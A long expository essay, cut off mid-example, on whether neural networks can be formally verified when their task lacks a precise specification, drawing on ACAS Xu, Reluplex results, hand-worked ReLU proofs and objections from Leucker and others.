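# Whether machine-learned systems can be meaningfully verified when their task cannot be precisely specified

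## What a proof about a program needs, and what training on examples provides

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a specification for every allowed input. A specification states precisely what the system must or must not do. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always halts and returns the factorial. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) recounts that he proved a small fact about each instruction and joined the facts together, a pattern that proofs about programs still follow. Chip designers now use such methods routinely.

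In machine learning, by contrast, engineers collect inputs together with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts a general-purpose formula until its outputs fit those answers. To prove, in Turing's sense, that a car's neural network recognises pedestrians correctly, someone would first have to define mathematically which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to do that, which is why the engineers trained a network instead of writing a program. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) says of telling dogs from cats that if we could write the definition, we probably would not need the network. A proof about the pedestrian network therefore has to be about something other than whether it recognises pedestrians, and it is not obvious how useful such a proof would be.

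### Three inputs, two outcomes

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the standard procedure. A verifier takes a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. For a device driver, S would be the driver's code, E the ways the operating system and the hardware can call it, and Φ a rule such as "the driver never releases a lock it does not hold". The verifier returns yes if S satisfies Φ in E, sometimes with a proof that others can check. Otherwise it returns no, usually with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property.

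The proof is about models, so it applies to the real system only as far as the models match it. For a neural network, even a small mismatch can matter. Verification tools often treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists this mismatch among the field's unsolved problems. The environment can be much harder to model. A device driver has a well-defined interface with its environment, but Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even list all the variables for a car in rush-hour traffic.

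When the system is a network on its own, the three inputs take a simpler form. The network is a function f that turns one list of numbers, x, into another, f(x). The property then usually reads:

**for all x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).**

The precondition P marks out the inputs that the property covers, and it is the only description of the environment. The postcondition Q must hold for the output f(x). A counterexample is any x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. In Albarghouthi's toy example, f(x) = x + 1, P is "x is at most 0.1" and Q is "the result is at most 1". The property fails because x = 0.1 gives 1.1.

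Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the function once, but no number of runs can confirm a yes, since P normally covers infinitely many inputs. The rules of the annual competition for network verifiers reflect this difference. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that each problem consisted of a network, a precondition and postcondition, and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, whether yes or no, and lost 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to produce a valid counterexample. In practice there is also a third result, since a tool can run out of time without reaching an answer, which scored nothing in the competition.

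### Complete and partial specifications

For some tasks, P and Q can define which outputs are correct for every input. Such a specification is complete. For example, a sorting program must return its inputs in ascending order, with nothing added or lost, and for any list of numbers exactly one output meets that requirement. A partial specification, or limited property, rules out only some wrong behaviour.

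It is easy to write a partial specification and believe it is complete. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that returns the largest number in a list. A natural postcondition is that the result is at least as large as every element. The program satisfies this postcondition, and the verifier accepts it. But the postcondition also permits 100 as the maximum of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. Excluding that answer requires a clause stating that the result is an element of the list, and a further clause must cover the empty list, for which this program returns −1. The weakest possible postcondition is "true", which every program satisfies.

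Huang and colleagues also measured the difference, using four wrong input-output pairs: 14, 100 and 3 as the maximum of the list above, and 99 as the result for the empty list. The weak specification, which covered only non-empty lists, excluded one of the four. Adding the clause about membership and dropping the restriction to non-empty lists raised that to three. The verifier passes both versions, so a successful proof is no evidence that the specification is strong. However, they count a specification as complete when it permits only what the existing program does, so if the program computes the wrong thing, a specification that describes the mistake exactly still gets a perfect score.

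A proof about a program is a form of verification, which establishes that the system meets its specification. It doesn't establish whether the system, or its specification, is what people actually wanted, which is the purpose of validation. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed verification and validation as the questions "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?"

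A proof can succeed even when the precondition or postcondition is wrong. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write specifications and proofs for programs, warns that narrowing the precondition to an easy case can leave out the behaviour the user asked for. The postcondition can also be too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well language models turn problem statements into formal specifications, includes a problem that required pairs of numbers with no common factor. GPT-5.3 Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows the pair (3, 6), so a verifier could certify an incorrect program. Another model made the opposite error, writing a specification so convoluted that it rejected correct solutions.

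In these cases a person can see the mistake by comparing the formal text with a clear statement of the task, because a phrase like "no common factor" has an exact meaning. There is no agreed definition of "shows a pedestrian", so developers have to train the system on examples.

### What training does

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one alone. For an image classifier, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, the outputs are one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the answer. An ordinary network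 of this kind has no loops and always halts after a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't need a separate proof that it halts, which was half of what Turing had to prove about his routine.

Training chooses the weights. The engineers start from a set of labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), such as photographs that people have marked "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". They also pick a loss function L, which measures how far the network's output for an example lies from its label; the squared difference is one option. With θ standing for all the weights and constants together, training looks for a θ that makes the average loss small:

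(1/m) · [L(θ, x₁, y₁) + … + L(θ, xₘ, yₘ)].

The usual method, gradient descent, starts with random weights, computes the direction of change that would lower the average error fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. The algorithm's only information about the task is the labels on m particular pictures, which don't include a definition of a pedestrian.

A property begins "for all x", whereas that average covers only the training examples. The average can be low even when the network makes serious errors on a few of them. Nearly all possible inputs are missing from the examples, and these add no term to the sum, so nothing in the objective directly constrains the network's output on them. The small greyscale images of handwritten digits that researchers use as a standard test have 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, which makes roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. Most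 are noise that no camera will ever produce, which is a reason to choose P with care, but the rest still far outnumber the images in any data set. Testing on fresh examples from the same source gives a fair estimate of how often the network errs on that source, but it puts no limit on the worst case. Even very accurate image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

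Bollig's notes describe a small network with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. With one choice of weights, it computes the larger of its two inputs exactly. With another, it is less clear what it computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Anyone who saw only those three results would call it a good approximation of the maximum. But for (−10, −10), all three units output zero, leaving only the final constant, and the network returns 0.07 instead of −10. The error is plain here because "the larger of two numbers" has a complete specification.

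### A proof worked by hand

A still smaller network is enough to show how a verifier gets from a handful of calculations to a statement about infinitely many inputs. It has one input x, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)
h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)
y = h₁ + h₂

The precondition is that x lies between 0 and 1. The postcondition is y ≤ 1.5.

The first attempt bounds each unit separately. As x runs from 0 to 1, the quantity 2x − 1 runs from −1 to 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The quantity 1 − x runs from 1 down to 0, so h₂ also lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is true but too weak to prove or refute the property.

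The bound overshoots because h₁ reaches 1 only at x = 1 and h₂ reaches 1 only at x = 0, but adding their separate limits assumes both can happen at once. Albarghouthi gives a starker example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always 0, yet bounding the two terms separately for x between 0 and 1 allows anything from −1 to 1, because this method doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x.

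The remedy is to split the range at x = 0.5 and bound each half by itself.

| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 |

On the left half, 2x − 1 is never positive, so h₁ is zero and y ≤ 1. On the right half, h₂ cannot exceed 0.5, so y ≤ 1.5. Every x between 0 and 1 lies in one of these halves, so the property holds for all of them.

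The true maximum is lower still, at 1. On the right half neither unit's sum is negative, so both ReLUs leave their sums unchanged and y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x. On the left half y = 1 − x. Cutting the range into ever smaller pieces and bounding the units separately would never quite prove that y ≤ 1, because on a last piece of width w, ending at x = 1, the method gives a bound of 1 + w. Treating each unit's on and off states as separate cases, and doing the algebra in each, gives the exact answer. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes both ways of splitting, by the input range and by the state of a ReLU. If the postcondition were y ≤ 0.9, no amount of splitting would prove it, and the verifier should return x = 0, where y = 1, as a counterexample.

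Real tools do the same thing on a larger scale. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern network verifiers, including the 2025 competition winner α,β-CROWN, combine case splitting with passing bounds from layer to layer. Bollig translates ReLU networks into formulas of linear arithmetic to prove that an algorithm can in principle always settle a property of this kind for them. But each ReLU whose state the bounds leave open can double the number of cases, which limits how large a network the tools can handle.

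The worked proof doesn't show whether y ≤ 1.5 was the right property to require. Suppose y is the dose in millilitres that a medical pump delivers, and anything above 0.8 harms the patient. The theorem is still true and its proof is still valid, but at x = 0 the pump delivers a harmful dose of 1 millilitre. The limit of 1.5 came from outside the mathematics, and for a pump, a pharmacologist could supply a better one.

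## The objection: a specification would need the knowledge that training replaces

No expert can supply the equivalent of a dose limit for a pedestrian detector, and some computer scientists conclude that formal verification is the wrong tool for most trained systems. Martin Leucker, who works on formal verification himself, argues in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks?* (2020) that machine learning is popular because the tasks people use it on lack a formal specification. He concludes that traditional verification is inappropriate without one. More diligent work would not supply the specification, because its absence is the reason for training a network in the first place.

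Leucker's point bears mainly on the postcondition, but Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot found a similar gap in the precondition. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), they wrote that verifying a model first requires defining its legal inputs, meaning all the inputs that people would like it to classify correctly. That set is often much larger than any test set, and nobody can list its members because it includes pictures that nobody has taken yet. A rule describing the set would have to separate realistic street scenes from visual noise, which looks about as hard as defining a pedestrian. Verifiers then worked instead with small neighbourhoods around known examples, and Goodfellow and Papernot considered these neighbourhoods somewhat arbitrary.

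Neither of them opposes verification. Testing that finds n failures shows that there are at least n, but someone defending a system against attackers wants to know that there are at most n, and both expected formal verification to provide such guarantees. They also raised the possibility that no model will ever be both fully robust and accurate, in which case no verifier could certify one. That worry is separate from Leucker's complaint, because a verifier that rejects a model and produces a counterexample has still done its job. Leucker's complaint is that for most trained systems nobody can state what the verifier should check.

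Researchers who build verification tools concede much of this. Seshia and colleagues grant that a formal definition of each kind of road user may be impossible to write, and they respond by specifying the whole car instead of its vision module. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) identifies two obstacles to verifying networks that turn camera images into information for a self-driving car. The allowed images are difficult to express as constraints, and the networks have millions of units. The ACPS Group at the University of Liverpool acknowledges in its slides that human experts may be unable to write a complete specification.

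### Three premises and a dilemma

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Engineers train a network where nobody can state which outputs are correct.
2. To verify the network, people must supply a precise statement about its outputs.
3. Any such statement that is strong enough to matter would amount to stating the correct function.

If all three are true, nobody can supply a statement strong enough to matter, and so nobody can carry out a verification that matters.

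The same reasoning can also be stated as a dilemma. If people have a strong specification, they could run it in place of the network, and if they have only a weak one, they may be able to prove that the network meets it but would learn nothing they wanted to know.

Both halves of the objection can apply to a single example. In *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016), Lindsey Kuper, then a researcher at Intel Labs, discussed a method that Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published in 2010 for proving that a network's output always stays within fixed bounds. They tested it on a network with three hidden units, trained on 141 examples, that predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the arm's six joint angles. Kuper found the property boring, since a programmer who needs outputs in a certain range can add a step that clamps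 them to it. Anyone could also compute the function by adding vectors, without machine learning. She wanted to see the method applied to something that is hard to do without learning, such as recognising handwritten digits, but it wasn't clear to her what safety would mean for a classifier.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, gives a more recent example of an uninformative proof in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone could prove that the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words lie between 0 and 1. This would be true whatever the model had learned, because the last step of such a model normally rescales its scores to fall in that range.

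### Weyuker and Polanyi

The idea behind premise 1 is older than the current use of neural networks. In 1982 the software testing researcher Elaine Weyuker described programs for which testers have no oracle, meaning no way to tell whether an output is correct. These included programs "written to determine the answer", which people wouldn't have needed if they had already known the answer.

Weyuker was writing about tests, and a single unknown answer is enough to spoil a test. A specification is a general statement, and people can have one without knowing any particular answer. There may be a 300-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows, but the definition of a prime factor is clear, and anyone with a computer can check a proposed pair by testing that both are prime and that their product is the original number. Weyuker also observed that testers can often tell that a result is wrong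 without knowing the right one. A tester who does this is using a partial specification, even if nobody has written it down.

The usual explanation of why people can't state what they know comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face from thousands but usually can't say how. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had not taken over. A programmer can't write down rules that the workers can't put into words. Autor saw machine learning as a possible way round this problem, because the machine infers the rules from examples.

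*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) brings Polanyi and Autor into the debate about specification. It describes automation as extracting a worker's skill and encoding it as a procedure, and machine learning as extending this to procedures that people would find very hard to describe. If training lets engineers build a system without putting this knowledge into words, then requiring a specification seems to mean that someone must put it into words after all.

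### Knowing how to compute an answer and knowing what counts as one

Polanyi's example does not fully support the objection. When people say that nobody understands a task, they may mean that nobody knows how to compute the answer, or that nobody knows what counts as a correct one. Polanyi was writing about how people recognise a face, which concerns the first meaning. *Formal Verification of Machine Learning* (Urban, 2024), a course on verification, also concerns the first meaning when it introduces machine learning as a source of software for tasks that are difficult or impossible to program explicitly.

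A specification only has to state what counts as correct. The DEDALUS system in Manna and Waldinger's *Synthesis* (1979) derived programs from specifications that expressed a program's purpose without giving any hint of the algorithm. The objectors therefore have to show that nobody can state what a correct answer is, not just that nobody could have programmed the task by hand. There is some evidence of this for driving. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), which takes automated vehicles as its example, reports that machine-learning models lack both a requirements specification (what the model must achieve) and a design specification (how it does so).

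The distinction helps more when there are more possible answers. Suppose a computer can quickly evaluate a specification R(x, y), which is true exactly when y is a correct output for the input x. If the only outputs are "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", a short program can try both and return the one that makes R true. For a classifier with a handful of labels, then, a usable specification already provides a way to compute the answer. Bollig was right that someone who could define dogs and cats in this way would probably not need the network. But if the output is a mathematical proof, a factory timetable or a pair of 150-digit factors, there are far too many candidates to try, so people can know exactly what they want and still need help finding it. The objection is therefore strongest for image recognition, where neural networks became well known, and much weaker for tasks whose answers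 are long but easy to check.

Even with pedestrians, people know what counts as correct in an everyday sense. They can check by looking at the picture or by going back to the street to find out who was standing there. A court could use the definition "a person on foot in the road", but nobody has a version of it in terms of pixel values, which are all that the network receives.

Other tasks are harder to specify, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues distinguish two reasons. The first is that some tasks may be too complex. They treat a formal specification as a program that checks whether a candidate program complies, and they measure a task's complexity by the length of the shortest such checker. They report a conjecture that for many tasks it would run to more than a million lines. Software companies maintain longer programs than that, so length alone would make a complete specification laborious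 to write but not impossible. But a person would struggle to read a million-line specification and judge whether it captured what people wanted, much as they would struggle with the network itself.

Their other reason is that people disagree about which posts are hate speech and may be unsure of their own view. There is then no single correct function for either examples or a specification to convey. For such tasks, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose specifying who decides and by what procedure, as constitutions do for laws. A verifier could then check, for example, whether a program counted the votes correctly, while the voters would still decide the outcome.

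### How well the premises hold up

Premise 1, that engineers train networks where nobody can state the correct outputs, is true of much image recognition but not of every network. In *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017), Kuper describes ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unpiloted aircraft. Its developers used a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft, which allowed for uncertain sensor readings, to generate a table that scored five pieces of advice, such as "strong left turn", in each of about 120 million situations. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes, and even a thinned-out version took up about two, too much for the onboard computer. Researchers therefore trained a network of only a few megabytes on the table's contents.

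The developers could already look up the answer for every situation in the table, and they wanted the network because it was small. This is a direct counterexample to the claim that anyone with a strong specification could do without the network. It is slightly imperfect because exact agreement with the table was not quite what anyone wanted. The network interpolates smoothly between the entries, so by some measures it did better than the table. Kuper instead asks whether the aircraft would be at least as safe with the network as with the table, and says that working out which properties are important to verify is itself a challenge.

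Premise 2 is that people must supply a precise statement about the network's outputs. Every proof does need a statement to prove, but the premise also makes two assumptions that are easier to doubt. The first is that the statement has to be about the network, when most people care more about whether the car hits anyone. The second is that people have to supply the statement without help from training. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, learn a description of the allowed inputs from data.

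Most of the disagreement is over premise 3, that a statement strong enough to matter would amount to stating the whole function. This premise confuses how much of the function a statement determines with how much anyone cares about the behaviour it forbids. For the medical pump, the rule "never more than 0.8 millilitres" barely narrows down the right dose for a particular patient, but it excludes every overdose.

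Kuper's clamp would enforce that rule in one line of code, and with it in place, a proof about the network's own range adds little. That is a good reason to prefer the clamp, but it doesn't make the rule trivial, since nobody would install a clamp for a rule that didn't matter. A similar guard can often enforce other rules that a program can check from one input and its output, if it has an acceptable output to substitute. Rules that compare two inputs are harder to enforce this way. For example, a rule might require that, other things being equal, a heavier patient never gets a smaller dose. A guard that checks one patient at a time can't detect a breach of this rule, whereas a proof can cover all pairs of patients.

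Machine learning researchers came across a comparative rule of this kind, that nearly identical pictures should get nearly identical answers. The rule doesn't define a pedestrian, yet most people would want a pedestrian detector to obey it. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that image classifiers are sensitive to imperceptible changes in a picture. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this finding as the first hint that the long-standing divide between research on programming languages and research on learning from data was less fundamental than people thought.

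Premise 3 is partly right. A network that gives every picture the same label perfectly satisfies the rule about similar pictures, but it is useless. Adding more rules of this kind can exclude more bad networks, but there is no reason to expect that satisfying them all would ever guarantee that a network recognises pedestrians. The objection therefore applies fully to anyone who wants a proof of that exact claim.

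Defenders of verification have made four main replies, and they don't all attack the argument at the same point:

| Reply | What its supporters deny |
|---|---|
| Prove limited properties that people already understand | Premise 3: a statement can matter without settling the whole function |
| Specify the whole system instead of the learned part | Premise 2: the statement need not be about the network's outputs |
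| Make the specification from examples or learned concepts | Premise 2: people need not supply the statement without help from training |
| Check each output instead of the network | Premise 1, for tasks where people can state what a correct answer is but can't easily compute one |

### Attacks on all program proofs

Two older and better-known objections to verification are easy to mistake for this one. If they succeeded, they would count against a proof about a sorting program as much as against a proof about a network.

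DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis (1977) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, referee it, rephrase it, generalise it and use the result. Proofs about programs, they said, are long, shallow and specific to one piece of software, so nobody has a reason to read them and this process never starts. They imagined a programmer who submits a 300-line package and comes back hours later to find the word "VERIFIED" followed by 20,000 lines of proof. In the better-known 1979 journal version, they also argued that real programs change constantly and are complex to specify.

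Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who favoured verification, answered the same year in a *Letter to the Editor*. In a later note he credits the paper with excellent observations, but complains that it contrasted a reasonable kind of engineering without verification with a version of verification that only the most naive enthusiasts believed in. The argument about unread proofs has also weakened since, because programs now routinely check long formal proofs that no referee would read.

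One passage in the 1977 paper comes close to the objection about learning. DeMillo and colleagues argue that a program's purpose is informal and often unstated, so the step from purpose to specification must also be informal. One of their examples of complexity is the payroll of the French national railways, where an employee has more than 3,000 pay rates, which depend on things like how long the train was travelling uphill. But somebody at the railway wrote those rates down, so formalising the rules is tedious but doesn't require inferring them from correct payslips. There are no such written rules for a pedestrian detector.

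The philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument in *Program verification* (1988). He held that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that no deduction can guarantee how a program performs, because a program is a causal model of that structure. In a reply headed *Editorial Process Verification*, a group of critics objected that he had misrepresented the goals of verification, which had never been to provide an absolute guarantee. Fetzer's point applies to neural networks, for example in the mismatch between exact and rounded arithmetic, but it applies equally to conventional software such as device drivers.

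Peter Ladkin, who works on system safety, gave a shorter answer to the claim that program verification is impossible. In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list, Ladkin (2019) noted that when the specification is equivalent to "true", the proof takes a single inference. This refutes the literal claim but doesn't answer the objection about learned systems, because every program meets that specification and so the proof shows nothing about what a particular system does.

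Ordinary software can lack a specification too. *Specifications Don't Exist*, from the formal verification company Galois, contrasts compilers and cryptographic libraries, which people have verified, with a web browser, which nobody has formally specified. But a browser's programmers chose its behaviour feature by feature and could in principle state each choice. The engineers who trained the pedestrian detector chose the examples, the network architecture and the loss function, and left the rule for recognising pedestrians to be learned in training.

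### Validation in place of verification

Leucker still sees a role for formal methods. He wants developers to ask Boehm's other question, whether they are building the right product, and he holds that formal evidence on that question requires turning informal requirements into formal ones. He and colleagues developed a technique for recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Their tool builds a simple state machine that imitates the network, checks a stated property on the imitation, and then tests any violation on the network. If the network also violates the property, the developers can examine that case and decide whether the network or the property is wrong. Leucker offers this as a way to find out whether the learned system is the right one. The procedure is much like checking a partial specification, so he is closer to the people who prove limited properties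 than his paper's title suggests.

Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, went further in a 2020 essay, *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering*. He argued that the trained model is itself a specification, which engineers obtain from data. On this view, if the software carries out the model's arithmetic correctly and the result is still wrong, the software has no bug, but the engineers may have the wrong model. Their remaining work is like gathering requirements for an ordinary program. They look for representative data, reconcile what users want with the law on privacy or fairness, and learn from cases the model doesn't fit. *Requirements and Risks* (El-Soufi and Fleischmann, 2020) draws on the essay for a university seminar.

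Kästner's proposal explains why "verify the network" can sound odd. If the model is the specification, there is nothing to compare it with except the code that runs it. But people normally validate a specification by reading it, and nobody can read the 600,000 or so weights of the ACAS Xu network and judge whether they amount to good advice. In practice the engineers would run the model on examples and look at the results. This is testing, and it has the limit that Goodfellow and Papernot described. Testing may be good enough for a film recommender, but someone who accepts all of Kästner's argument could still want a proof that an aircraft's network never advises a turn towards the other plane, and could count that proof as part of the validation.

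## First reply: prove limited properties that are already understood

A network that advises aircraft which way to turn is also the standard example for people who reject the objection. They accept that nobody can define correct behaviour for most trained networks, but they deny premise 3. They argue that a statement can matter a great deal even if it excludes only outputs already known to be wrong and leaves most of the function open.

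### Ordinary software

Other conventional programs besides the web browser lack a complete specification. In *Specifications Don't Exist*, written for Galois, Mike Dodds argues that outside a few domains there is reason to think nobody can write a precise and coherent one. His main example is the PDF document format, which has a well-maintained standard and a huge number of programs that read it. Galois spent several years trying to formalise it. In a large collection of PDF files, some clearly followed the standard and some were clearly attacks, but nobody could classify the majority as good or bad. Users blame the program when a file won't open, so every PDF reader repairs faulty files in its own slightly different way. Galois's eventual specification matched neither what existing readers do nor what the researchers thought readers should do.

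Dodds has himself worked on proofs for parsers, cryptography and protocols, among other things, according to the slides of his talk *Proofs in the Wild* (Dodds, 2024). He also gives the borrow checker of the programming language Rust as an example of a useful guarantee that needs very little specification. This part of the compiler tracks which parts of a program may use each piece of memory. It rejects a program if, say, one part could still read a piece of memory after another has released it. Programs that pass, and that stay within the safe part of the language, will not produce memory errors. The check works without any definition of a web browser or a PDF reader, but passing it is no evidence that a program does its job well, since a browser that only ever shows a blank page can pass.

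Leucker could fairly answer that memory safety is the same rule for every program, whatever its task. Guaranteeing it for an ordinary neural network takes almost no extra work, because the network carries out a fixed sequence of arithmetic. So the reply needs properties that concern the task itself. Pavel Panchekha, a computer scientist, observes that people can often formalise a system's lower-level requirements even when they cannot formalise its highest goals, such as being attractive. He cites a project to verify the software that controls a hospital's neutron therapy machine. The best-documented case among neural networks is the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

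### From a table to 45 networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the ACAS Xu lookup table was computed from a partially observable Markov decision process. Such a model gives the probability of each way a situation could develop after each possible action, and it assigns penalties to bad outcomes, which here were midair collisions and unnecessary alerts. Solving the model produced the scores in the table, where the lowest score marks the best advice.

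Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Researchers chose nine values for the time and had five possible previous advisories, so they trained 45 networks, one for each combination. Each network takes the other five quantities, passes them through six layers containing 300 ReLUs in all, and returns a score for each possible advisory. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

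Anyone with the table can check the networks against every entry. But the networks also give advice for the infinitely many situations between entries, and that advice could be wrong. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for the same reason.

### What the engineers required

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, and Cordeiro and colleagues credit nine to the engineers who designed the system. The best known is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. A person doesn't have to know whether left or right is the better turn to see that carrying on is wrong. In the formal version, "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score when all of these hold:

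- The intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away.
- Its direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the aircraft's own by at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite.
- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

This is much narrower than the English sentence, so someone who heard only the English version could easily think the proof covered more than it does. At those speeds the gap closes at more than 1,900 feet per second, so the two aircraft are less than a second from meeting. The property doesn't cover an intruder straight ahead at 10,000 feet, when a turn would do far more good. It also exempts three of the 45 networks, those for cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute.

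### How Katz and colleagues checked the properties

To prove a property, Reluplex searches for an input that breaks it. Trying every combination of on and off states for 300 ReLUs could mean checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The tool instead extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first lets their values violate the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one by one. If the same ReLU needs repair five times, the tool splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU on and one with it off.

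Reluplex saves work when the inequalities in a case contradict each other, because it can discard that case without deciding the states of the other ReLUs. If it discards every case, no input breaks the property. It often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs to settle the rest. Earlier tools built for this purpose had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

These were the results in 2017:

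| Property, in brief | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 109.6 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23.0 |
| Intruder straight ahead and closing: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
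| Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Refuted | 11.1 |
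| Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| Intruder far away, in a different region: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The refutations are at least as informative as the proofs. For the case with previous advice "weak left", Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it. The 35 networks that broke the second property strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. People later judged this behaviour acceptable, so the mistake was in the property, not the networks.

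The proofs themselves could also be wrong, because Reluplex computed with rounded numbers. It monitored the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues left a full guarantee against rounding mistakes for later work.

Verifiers now solve these problems very quickly. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the 2025 competition, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives running times for the following year. It identifies the problems only by number, but their order and answers fit the ten properties above. If that matching is right, a verifier called PyRAT proved the property about a closing intruder for the same 42 networks in about 51 seconds altogether, compared with nearly eight hours in 2017.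 The competition also checked the three exempt networks, which were the only ones that broke the rule. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to the ban on strong turns, the property on which Reluplex had reached no answer, in 0.37 seconds. Better hardware probably explains part of the speed-up.

### What training replaced

ACAS Xu also counts against premise 1, because its developers trained a network to save the storage that a lookup table needed, not because they didn't understand the task. They had already put their understanding into the costs they assigned to collisions and needless alerts. When the network disagreed with the table over "weak left", they therefore had an independent answer to compare it with.

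Few trained systems come with a table of the answers, as ACAS Xu does, so it is a poor guide to machine learning in general. But the competition includes other networks for tasks that people could already do without a network. Some predict solutions to an optimisation problem for electricity grids. Engineers can write down what a solution must satisfy: the power flowing into and out of each point has to balance, and no line may carry more than its limit. The verifiers check how badly the network's predictions can violate these constraints. Other networks stand in for a database index, which finds where a record is, and the specification bounds how far off the prediction can be.

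For the reply to be of much use, though, it also has to work where premise 1 is true.

### Higher income should not lower a credit score

Lending is such a case. A bank trains a network on past loans because nobody can write down which applicants will repay. The bank may nevertheless be sure of some things, for instance that a higher income, all else equal, should never lower an applicant's score. A rule of this kind is called monotonicity. If x₁ is the applicant's income, the other entries of x are the remaining facts on the application, and f(x) is the score, the rule is:

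**for all x and x′, if x′₁ ≥ x₁ and x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every j other than 1, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).**

This property compares two runs of the network, so a verifier has to analyze two copies of it together. Katz and colleagues did the same for a different comparative property. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and they could complete such proofs only for small networks. Until recently, the competition's standard file format couldn't express properties that involve more than one run of a network, but Ladner and colleagues report that a version released in 2026 can.

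A small example shows what such a check can find. Let i be income and d be debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and suppose training has produced

score = max(0, i − d) − ½ · max(0, i − 8).

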